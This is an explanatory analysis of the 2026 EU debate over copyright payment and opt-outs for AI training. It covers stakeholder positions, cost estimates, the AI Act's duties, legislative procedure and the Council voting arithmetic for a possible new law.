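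At least one business group, Connect Europe, did not oppose new legislation. In June, it asked in its *views on the Copyright in the Digital Single Market Directive revision* (2026) that any revision stay targeted and proportionate. It represents telecoms operators, which use AI but mostly do not train large models.

### American and European developers

According to Open Future, Meta took the hardest line and wanted the EU to abolish the opt-out, which lets a songwriter, for example, stop companies from training on lyrics she has posted online. The trade groups defend the opt-out because their case for the exception depends on it.

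Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of large language models, proposed a statutory levy on commercial AI revenue to pay for the copyrighted work used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Companies would still need licences for later stages, such as fine-tuning a model on specialised material or fetching articles to answer questions. France Digitale, which represents French start-ups, asked the Commission to explore a copyright exception with mandatory compensation but no opt-out for rights holders.

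The levy Mistral has asked for would give the company legal certainty and spare it thousands of negotiations that Google could afford more easily. It would also apply to American competitors selling in Europe. But rights holders might lose their right to refuse the use of their work, which GESAC and the record labels want to keep. Only seven of the 432 replies backed a levy on AI providers.

### Does the mining exception already strike a balance?

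The industry's basic argument is that Article 4 lets developers train AI on the open web while letting copyright owners refuse, and that the power to refuse leads to licensing deals. *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026), published in February by the German internet industry association eco, cites the growing number of partnerships between media and technology companies. It also warns that reopening the directive would cause long-lasting legal uncertainty, an objection that applies to almost any new law.

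The advocate general's opinion of 3 November gives the industry some legal support, since he found that the exception passes the three-step test. But the exception may still be bad policy even if it is lawful, and the opt-out works badly in practice. Open Future counted 151 replies, from all sides of the debate, that described the current opt-out signals as broken.

Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright* (July 2026) defends robots.txt partly by citing a survey in which almost 84 per cent of websites used it. Such wide use doesn't show that the file works as a copyright opt-out, because most sites adopted it to manage search engines. Bitkom acknowledges that robots.txt can only allow or disallow access, and supports work on a more detailed standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international standards body. CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, calls robots.txt "an unacceptable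 format for opt-outs".

An opt-out can also come too late. CCIA Europe's *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) says that selecting data and training a model often take 12 months or longer, and that developers cannot change a complex dataset partway through. If the songwriter opts out in March, a company that finalized its dataset in February may still release a model the following winter that was trained on her lyric.

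CCIA Europe also complains that member states have implemented Article 4 differently, which forces companies to keep separate compliance processes for different countries. The complaint is reasonable, but it also supports some kind of EU action.

The Commission has not accepted that current copyright law strikes the right balance. In its July reply to Parliament's resolution, the European Commission (2026) said it would examine the impact of the text and data mining exceptions and whether they were still relevant. It would also explore whether creators' problems with AI called for changes to copyright law or additional measures.

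Supporters of new law have the stronger argument on payment, because the opt-out does not help copyright holders who would happily allow training for a fair price but are too small for anyone to negotiate with.

### Is it too early to judge the AI Act?

CCIA Europe and Bitkom both want the EU to see how the AI Act's copyright duties work before adding more. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties only on 2 August 2026, less than four months before the fifteen governments made their request. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

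Most large developers have also signed the voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Under the copyright chapter, a company promises to:

- write a copyright policy and follow it
- respect paywalls and other technical barriers when it crawls the web, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently
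- obey robots.txt and other widely used opt-out signals
- take steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works unlawfully
- name a contact person and handle rights holders' complaints.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. eco made much the same criticism. Rights holders were unhappy for the opposite reason. In June 2025, *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI*, an opinion piece in The Irish Times by a member of the European Parliament, warned that the code risked becoming "a fragile compromise text" between the two camps.

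After four months of enforcement, it is hard to tell whether companies keep these promises. It is easier to judge how the public training summaries could help creators, because Bitkom describes how to use them. It says rights holders should look for their website among the listed domains, check whether the company used a public dataset that contains their work, complain to the authorities, or test the model itself.

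The songwriter would learn little from this because her website is too small for the list of domains. If the company names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, she can look up her site's address there, but a match would not prove that the company kept her page after filtering. The AI Office can request more detailed documents when it investigates a complaint, but she has no right to see them. Tests of whether a large language model was trained on a particular text often do little better than chance.

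The industry still has a point that lawmakers would write better disclosure rules after seeing a year or two of summaries and investigations. Even a proposal made in early 2027 would take time to pass, so they would have some of that evidence before a law took effect. ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), from a US think tank, supports proportionate transparency as a middle ground. Rights holders want much more. Open Future counted 185 replies that asked developers to disclose the individual works they used and 13 that defended summaries.

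The argument for waiting is much weaker against a right to payment, because the AI Act does not require companies to pay for works whose owners have not opted out.

### What would new rules cost?

The industry's most prominent figure comes from *The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026), a study by Implement Consulting Group that CCIA Europe and Google commissioned. The study estimates that the EU would put €600 billion a year in economic value at risk by restricting commercial text and data mining. This figure does not measure what companies would spend on licences or compliance.

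The consultants start from an estimate that generative AI could add €1.65 trillion a year to the EU economy after ten years. They then estimate how much of that restrictions could destroy:

| Source of loss | Value at risk per year |
|---|---|
| Slower adoption of AI | €175 billion |
| Less powerful AI | €275 billion |
| Less productive research | €90 billion |
| Less AI development in the EU | €60 billion |

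The estimated loss from slower adoption assumes that restrictions would delay adoption by one year. There may well be some delay, but the consultants chose its length. The starting figure is also uncertain. Implement estimates that AI will raise productivity in the EU by a net 0.35 per cent a year. That is five times as high as a forecast for the United States in its own comparison, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, of about 0.07 per cent a year.

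The estimated €275 billion loss from less powerful AI draws on an experiment with Apertus, a Swiss language model. Researchers fine-tuned the same base model on two versions of a dataset, one unfiltered and one filtered by licence. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 0.51 with the unfiltered data and 0.25 with the filtered data. CCIA Europe cites this as evidence of what happens when developers train only on public-domain data. But the researchers filtered only the fine-tuning data, not the pre-training data. The questions normally have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.25. The model scored 0.33 with another openly licensed dataset, and Thelle and colleagues acknowledge that filtering barely affected simpler tasks. The result shows that fine-tuning data matters, but one test of one small model is weak evidence for a loss of that size.

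The estimate also fits some schemes much better than others. If the EU required a licence for every work, developers would lose data. Mistral's levy would keep the data available, and the German plan would change little, because owners can already opt out. A payment is also not in itself a loss to the economy. If a French company pays a French songwriter €100, France as a whole is no poorer.

### Would small European developers suffer most?

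CCIA Europe criticised the European Parliament's report on copyright and AI for proposing what amounted to a "compliance tax". It argued that start-ups could not negotiate complex licences with major publishers and would be priced out of the market. Bitkom's *Call for Evidence on the Copyright DSM Directive* (2026) argued in June that overlapping EU laws already burden small companies and start-ups the most.

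This argument is convincing for individual licences, because legal work rarely costs less for a small client. In a hypothetical example, a developer that needs 200 licences and spends €5,000 on lawyers for each would spend €1 million in total. That is half the annual revenue of a start-up that earns €2 million, but 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns €500 million.

A payment of 2 per cent of revenue, by contrast, would cost the start-up at most €40,000 and the larger company €10 million. Lawmakers could also exempt companies below a certain size. The positions of Mistral and France Digitale suggest that at least some European developers would accept a payment in return for secure access to data. However, many start-ups have revenue long before they make a profit, and those that build on another company's model could also pay indirectly through higher prices.

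Some European companies rely on data mining without producing anything that competes with creators. Thelle and colleagues mention Heuritech, a French company that analyses public social media images to forecast fashion trends. A general requirement to get permission for mining could ruin its business, while an output payment would probably not affect it. DeepL, the German translation company, is a harder case because its translations may well compete with human translators. It trained its models on about a billion pairs of sentences from websites.

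### Can developers trace individual works?

eco argues that modern datasets are so large that listing their contents or identifying individual rights holders is practically impossible. Bitkom adds that copyright needs no registration in the EU and that no complete index of online content exists.

Finding a work in a dataset is easier than these critics suggest. Common Crawl publishes an index of the web addresses it has copied. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches several trillion fragments of a model's training text for passages identical to those in its answers, usually within seconds. A developer could search the datasets it has kept for a lyric in the same way, but may be unable to search old ones it has deleted.

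Identifying the owner is harder. A web page doesn't reliably show who wrote the lyrics on it, and even the person who posted them may not know. Shared databases of works and owners could help. Open Future counted 155 replies in favour of such infrastructure and 25 against. A central register of opt-outs is more divisive. Parliament wanted the EU's intellectual property office to run one, according to Brussels Signal (2026), but Bitkom, CISAC and GESAC oppose the idea. Bitkom points out that a developer could not safely assume that an unregistered work was free to use.

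Nobody can yet measure how much one lyric contributed to a large model, so eco concludes that individual claims to payment have no causal basis. Being unable to measure this is a serious problem for any law that prices each work by its influence, but it matters much less for a levy, which collecting societies could distribute as they do private copying levies.

The industry also calls a presumption of use unworkable, but a company would need to search only its own training data to answer a songwriter's claim, not an index of the whole internet. Bitkom has a stronger argument against an irrebuttable presumption, which it attributes to a French proposal. Under such a rule, a company that had broken its transparency duties could be liable for using a song even if it could prove it had never copied the song.

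One idea is for the EU's intellectual property office to check claims in confidence, so that the data can be searched without being published. Bitkom worries about trade secrets and cyberattacks, but accepts that these problems do not rule out such a system.

### Can the EU regulate training abroad?

CCIA Europe argues that applying EU rules to AI training outside the EU would violate the principle that copyright is territorial, which it traces to Article 5 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. It also rejects the view that the AI Act's preamble extends EU copyright rules to such training. Bitkom warns of conflicting laws and possible retaliation.

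Supporters can reply that the EU would be setting conditions for selling a product in Europe, not deciding whether someone in California broke the law. The EU already does this with cosmetics, which companies may not sell there if they relied on new animal tests to prove them safe under EU rules, even if they ran the tests in another country. A duty to respect opt-outs before offering a model in Europe would work similarly. A company could obey both American and European law by following the stricter one, because no American law requires it to copy works whose owners have opted out.

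That reply is less convincing for a payment, because a European charge for copying a song lawfully in the United States would look very much like applying EU copyright law abroad. An output payment, tied to what a system generates in the EU, avoids most of this difficulty. Szpunar similarly concluded that the press publishers' right could apply to chatbots' use of articles without breaching territoriality.

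Compliance could still be expensive if every country set its own conditions, and companies might respond by releasing models later in Europe or not at all. Thelle and colleagues report that some major AI products already reached the EU between four months and more than a year late. Those delays had several causes, including competition and privacy law, so they don't show that copyright rules would also lead companies to hold products back.

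On 1 September, before the fifteen states made their November request, the US Justice Department asked a court in Manhattan to treat the training of large language models as fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without a licence. According to Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*, the department warned that a stricter approach would slow scientific progress and weaken national security. The filing was about The New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, not European law, but a government that considers free training a matter of national security is unlikely to welcome European rules that require payment for it. President Trump had already threatened tariffs in 2025 against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

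### Libraries and open-access groups

Libraries, researchers and open-knowledge groups sent 65 of the replies to the Commission's call for evidence. Like the technology industry, many defended the mining exceptions, but their main concern was access to knowledge. They particularly wanted to protect Article 3, which covers scientific research.

Their worry is clearest in the proposal to exclude generative AI from text and data mining, which 72 replies supported. Articles 3 and 4 share one definition of mining. If lawmakers narrowed that definition to stop companies from training chatbots without permission, they could also stop a university from training a language model for research. Lawmakers could avoid this by changing only Article 4.

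The alliance with the industry broke down over access to research, on which technology companies mostly stayed silent. Open Future counted 73 replies in favour of a mandatory research exception that contracts cannot override and of a right for researchers to republish their work. Fifty-one of these came from the library and research sector. Another 58 replies were opposed, all but one from rights holders.

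Creative Commons asked in October for researchers to be allowed to share the datasets they mine. A university team can copy thousands of novels to study how language has changed, but it may not be able to give the collection to another university that wants to check the results. Creative Commons also wanted the exception that permits this copying to cover partnerships with companies, which would give news publishers more reason to worry about it.

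Some of these groups accept that AI companies should pay, but disagree with creators about who should get the money. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, proposed the same kind of levy as Creative Commons, with the money going to an information fund rather than to individual creators. Open Future would replace the opt-out with a statutory right to payment that creators could not sign away, and would share the money with others besides the usual beneficiaries of copyright.

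Users had few representatives in the debate. EDRi, the network of European digital rights groups, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, were central to the fight over the 2019 directive, but neither replied to the call for evidence in June. Euroconsumers was the only consumer group to reply, and it wanted creators to receive compensation when companies start earning money from AI, rather than when they train it.

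## What has to happen before a new law can exist?

Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, only the Commission can propose EU laws, with a few exceptions that do not cover copyright. The fifteen states could therefore ask the Commission for a copyright bill but could not introduce one themselves.

The fifteen states would have had enough votes to make a more formal request. Under Article 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Council can request a proposal from the Commission by a simple majority, which is 14 of the 27 states. The thirteen states that wrote in December would have been one short. The Commission may still decline such a request, but it has to give its reasons.

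Neither Schlinger nor Hesse mentions a vote of this kind in November, and ministers did not vote on earlier requests either. According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2025), Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain raised AI and copyright in May 2025, with spoken support from France, and the Council only "took note". The eight-state item of May 2026 also appeared under "any other business" in the Council's minutes. Ministers use that part of the agenda to inform each other and take no decisions under it.

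An earlier joint letter suggests that the Commission can be slow to respond. In the Swedish Government's *Joint letter regarding the need for a legislative proposal* (2024), several governments asked Virkkunen on 13 December 2024 for a legislative proposal on how far EU copyright law applies internationally. This seems to be the same issue as the payments for foreign sound recordings in the Commission's current plans. If so, the call for evidence came seventeen months after the letter, and two years after the letter there is still no proposal.

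### From proposal to law

The Commission sends any proposal to the European Parliament and the Council at the same time. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that the EU should leave the matter to member states. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee would normally draft amendments. In the Council, national officials go through the text article by article before ambassadors and ministers settle any remaining disagreements.

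Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, to agree on a single text, which both institutions must approve. Most EU laws pass at this first reading, which has no deadline. If the two cannot agree, up to two more readings follow, with fixed time limits. The proposal fails if they still disagree after that.

The Commission also has considerable power during these talks. Under Article 293 of the same treaty, the Council can change a Commission proposal against the Commission's will only if all 27 states agree. Suppose the Commission proposes mediation between AI companies and rights holders but no right to payment. Fifteen states with enough of the EU's population could add that right if the Commission agreed. If the Commission refused, a single government could block the change. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal before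 the Council has acted, although the Court of Justice requires it to justify doing so.

It is therefore much easier to get a payment for creators into the Commission's first draft than to add one later. For governments that want this payment, the months before the package comes out are probably the most important.

The legal basis could also be a problem. The EU usually harmonises copyright under Article 114, which allows majority voting but excludes taxes. EU tax laws need unanimity. An opponent of the German output plan could argue that its charge is a tax. This argument would probably fail if collecting societies passed the money on to rights holders, since the EU already accepts private copying levies that work this way. The argument would be stronger against the general information fund that Creative Commons and COMMUNIA want, because the money would not compensate the people whose works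 the companies used.

### What Parliament has asked for

Parliament looks like the easier institution to persuade. On 10 March 2026, 460 of its 720 members voted for the resolution on copyright and generative AI. The text came from the *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had also led Parliament's work on the 2019 Copyright Directive.

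The resolution goes further than the November request in several ways. Besides payment for past use and EU rules for models trained abroad, members want a European register of every copyrighted work used to train AI models, showing whether the artist has opted out, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). A songwriter could look up her lyrics in it, but it would be far larger than a register of opt-outs alone.

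Other demands have little to do with payment. *European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI*, from the Network of European Museum Organisations (NEMO), lists demands for clearer labels on content that AI generates on its own and stronger action by online services against deepfakes.

The resolution does not bind the Commission. Parliament can make a stronger request under Article 225, which lets a majority of all its members, currently 361, formally ask for a proposal. The Commission must then explain itself if it declines, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in 2019 to answer such requests with a legislative act. The resolution's 460 votes would have been enough, but its file number, as the Council of the EU cites it, ends in "INI", the code for an ordinary own-initiative report, rather than "INL", the code for a formal request for legislation.

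Parliament could still make a formal request, though there is little point while the Commission is preparing a package. A request would be more useful if the package came out without a law on AI.

The 460 votes are a good sign for supporters of a new law, but weaker evidence of support for any particular bill. A member can vote for fair pay in a resolution without deciding who pays, how much, or whether creators may refuse, all of which a bill has to settle.

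### Do the signatories have enough votes?

A copyright law needs a qualified majority in the Council. At least 55 per cent of member states must vote for it, and they must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Fifteen of the 27 states, or 55.6 per cent, is the smallest number that meets the first condition. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because only votes in favour count.

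The second condition is harder to check, since press accounts name only six of the fifteen November signatories. On Eurostat's figures for 1 January 2025, rounded to the nearest 100,000, these six have the following populations:

| State | Population (millions) |
|---|---|
| Germany | 83.6 |
| France | 68.6 |
| Spain | 49.1 |
| Poland | 36.5 |
| Netherlands | 18.0 |
| Austria | 9.2 |
| **Total** | **265.0** |

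The EU had about 450.4 million people, so these six states had 58.8 per cent of them. The fifteen states need 292.8 million to reach 65 per cent, so the other nine must have at least 27.8 million between them.

They very probably do. Italy, with 58.9 million people, would be enough by itself. Romania would also be enough, however small the other eight were, and so would any two of Belgium, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Portugal and Sweden. The table gives the range and one plausible case within it, in which the five other states behind the May note signed again in November.

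| Supporters | Number of states | Share of EU population | Qualified majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six named states plus the nine smallest others | 15 | 63.2% | No |
| The six, the five other May signatories and the four smallest others | 15 | 66.4% | Yes |
| The six named states plus the nine largest others | 15 | 91.8% | Yes |
| The thirteen states of 3 December | 13 | 27% to 88% | No |

Newer population figures, or the official ones the Council adopts each year for its votes, would shift these percentages by at most a few tenths of a point, which would not change any of the answers.

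The December range is wide because Satellifacts and the other openly available summaries name only one of the thirteen states, Germany. The range runs from Germany plus the twelve smallest states to Germany plus the twelve largest others. It doesn't affect the result, because thirteen states are two fewer than the fifteen required.

Thirteen states can, however, block a law in the Council by withholding their votes, which leaves at most fourteen in favour. A group of four or more states can also block one if together they have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The minimum of four prevents three large countries from blocking a law that everyone else wants.

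This gives the December group some bargaining power. If the Commission proposed better opt-outs but no payment for creators, the thirteen could refuse to pass the law until the Commission added payment. The threat would work only if they preferred no law to a modest one, which seems doubtful. A government that wants creators to be paid usually wants better transparency too, and blocking the law would mean giving up that transparency to hold out for payment.

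Opponents would find it hard to block a law by population. As long as the six named states stay together, the other 21 have only 41.2 per cent of the EU's people. Without Italy they have 28.1 per cent, which is too little to block a law. Even with Italy, opponents would need states with more than three-quarters of the population of the other 20. Winning over thirteen governments, many of them in small states, would be easier. The number of states is therefore a greater concern for supporters than population, because fifteen is the minimum. If Malta, with about 570,000 people, were among the fifteen and changed its mind, the group would need another state.

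Italy and Hungary are possible replacements, since both backed the May 2025 item on AI and copyright. But that item was about safeguarding copyright and ensuring transparency under the AI Act, so backing it does not show that either government wants a new payment.

### What a signature is worth

A government that signed the call asked for a proposal, but it can still vote against the one it gets. The states asked for both fair payment and continued access to works for AI companies, and a law could disappoint any of them on either point. A different minister may also cast the vote, since industry ministers normally decide on copyright. Industry ministers hear from start-ups and companies that buy AI services, as well as from the musicians and publishers that culture ministers answer to at home.

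Germany's position is less secure than its leadership of both calls suggests. Germany usually abstains on an EU law when the ministries in its coalition government cannot agree. Weimer's office and the justice ministry support payment, but a detailed text would also have to satisfy the economy and digital ministries.

The history of the 2019 Copyright Directive shows how far positions can move between a proposal and the final vote:

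| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2016 | The Commission proposes the directive |
| 25 May 2018 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |
| 5 July 2018 | Parliament rejects its committee's negotiating position, by 318 votes to 278 |
| 12 September 2018 | Parliament adopts an amended position, by 438 to 226 |
| 13 February 2019 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 26 March 2019 | Parliament approves it, by 348 to 274 |
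| 15 April 2019 | The Council approves it, with 19 states for, 6 against and 3 abstaining |
| 7 June 2021 | Deadline for national laws |

In six months, Parliament's majority shrank from 212 votes for its own position to 74 for the final text. Before the final vote, a motion to let members vote on individual articles failed by five votes. If it had passed, they might have removed the most disputed parts, including the press publishers' right.

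Member states also changed position in the Council. Germany opposed the negotiating position in May 2018 but voted for the directive in April 2019. The nineteen states in favour had about 71 per cent of the EU's population, including about 16 points from Germany, so the directive would have failed without German support. Italy and Poland supported the negotiating position but opposed the final directive. Italy's government had changed between the two votes.

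Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden voted against, and Belgium, Estonia and Slovenia abstained. At least two of the opponents, the Netherlands and Poland, signed the November 2026 request. Estonia and Slovenia were among the eight states behind the May note.

A government could have opposed Article 17, the main subject of the 2019 fight, on grounds of free expression and now want AI companies to pay for training, without having changed its mind. Article 17 makes platforms such as YouTube responsible for copyrighted material that users upload. Critics feared that platforms would install automatic filters and block lawful videos. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul part of the article and lost in 2022.

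The technology industry strongly opposed the directive. When the Council agreed its position in 2018, the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned in *EU Countries’ Adopted Position on Copyright Will Hurt Internet Users* (2018) of "irreparable damages" to fundamental rights, the economy, research and innovation. It also cited a warning from 169 academics against the press publishers' right, but lawmakers kept the right. An AI law is likely to meet similar opposition, and the companies opposing it would have much more money at stake, though the industry would be less united because Mistral supports a levy.

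### How long it could take

The 2019 directive was adopted two years and seven months after it was proposed, and the deadline for member states to apply it came four years and nine months after the proposal. If the Commission made a proposal at the end of March 2027 and lawmakers kept the same pace, they would adopt the law in October 2029 and member states would have until the end of 2031 to apply it.

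That schedule runs past the next European elections, in mid-2029. A new Parliament can continue with unfinished bills, but many of the people who negotiated them will have left. Supporters will therefore want to finish by spring 2029, which leaves about two years. This is possible, since Parliament approved the last directive under similar time pressure, two months before the May 2019 elections.

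The choice between a regulation and a directive makes a difference of years. A regulation applies directly, though lawmakers usually give companies some time to prepare. A directive must first be written into national law. In July 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 states that had not fully reported their laws under the 2019 directive on time. Poland didn't finish its law until 2024, eight years after the directive was proposed.

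A right to payment would take even longer, because collecting societies and AI companies would have to agree on rates, or a court or public body would have to set them. Even if everything went fairly well, a songwriter would be unlikely to receive money under a new directive before about 2031.

### Pressure for fewer rules

Any proposal will also face governments that want less EU law. In September 2026 Austria led thirteen states in asking for systematic checks on new EU rules and a thorough clear-out of existing ones, according to Euronews' *13 EU-Staaten fordern umfassende Vereinfachung von EU-Gesetzen* (2026).

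Austria also signed the November copyright request. At least one state had to be in both groups, because they have thirteen and fifteen members and the EU has only 27. Austria is the only shared member known so far, so the overlap could be anywhere from one state to most of each group.

The September group had thirteen members, the number needed to block a law, but it did not ask the Commission to leave copyright alone. A government can want fewer rules in general and a new one for AI companies without contradicting itself. It may be more selective about the new rule, and might prefer a payment that requires only one revenue declaration a year to a duty to list every work used in training.

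The ministers who would vote on a copyright law have already discussed the subject in the debate on better regulation that the Council of the EU lists for 3 December.

### Dates to watch

The Court of Justice has not announced when it will rule in Like Company v Google, and the Commission has set no date for its report on the 2019 directive. The following steps do have dates, although the Commission could miss its own:

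- **1 January 2027:** Lithuania takes over the chair of the Council from Ireland. It would lead the first talks between governments if the Commission's proposal came on time.
- **First quarter of 2027:** The Commission plans to publish its package on digital transformation, simplification and copyright. NEMO also expects the Commission's AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors in early 2027. A strategy creates no legal duties.
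- **1 July 2027:** Greece, one of the eight states behind the May note, takes over the chair and can decide how much time the Council spends on the file.
- **2 August 2027:** The AI Act's copyright duties start to apply to older general-purpose AI models.
- **Mid-2029:** EU citizens elect a new Parliament.
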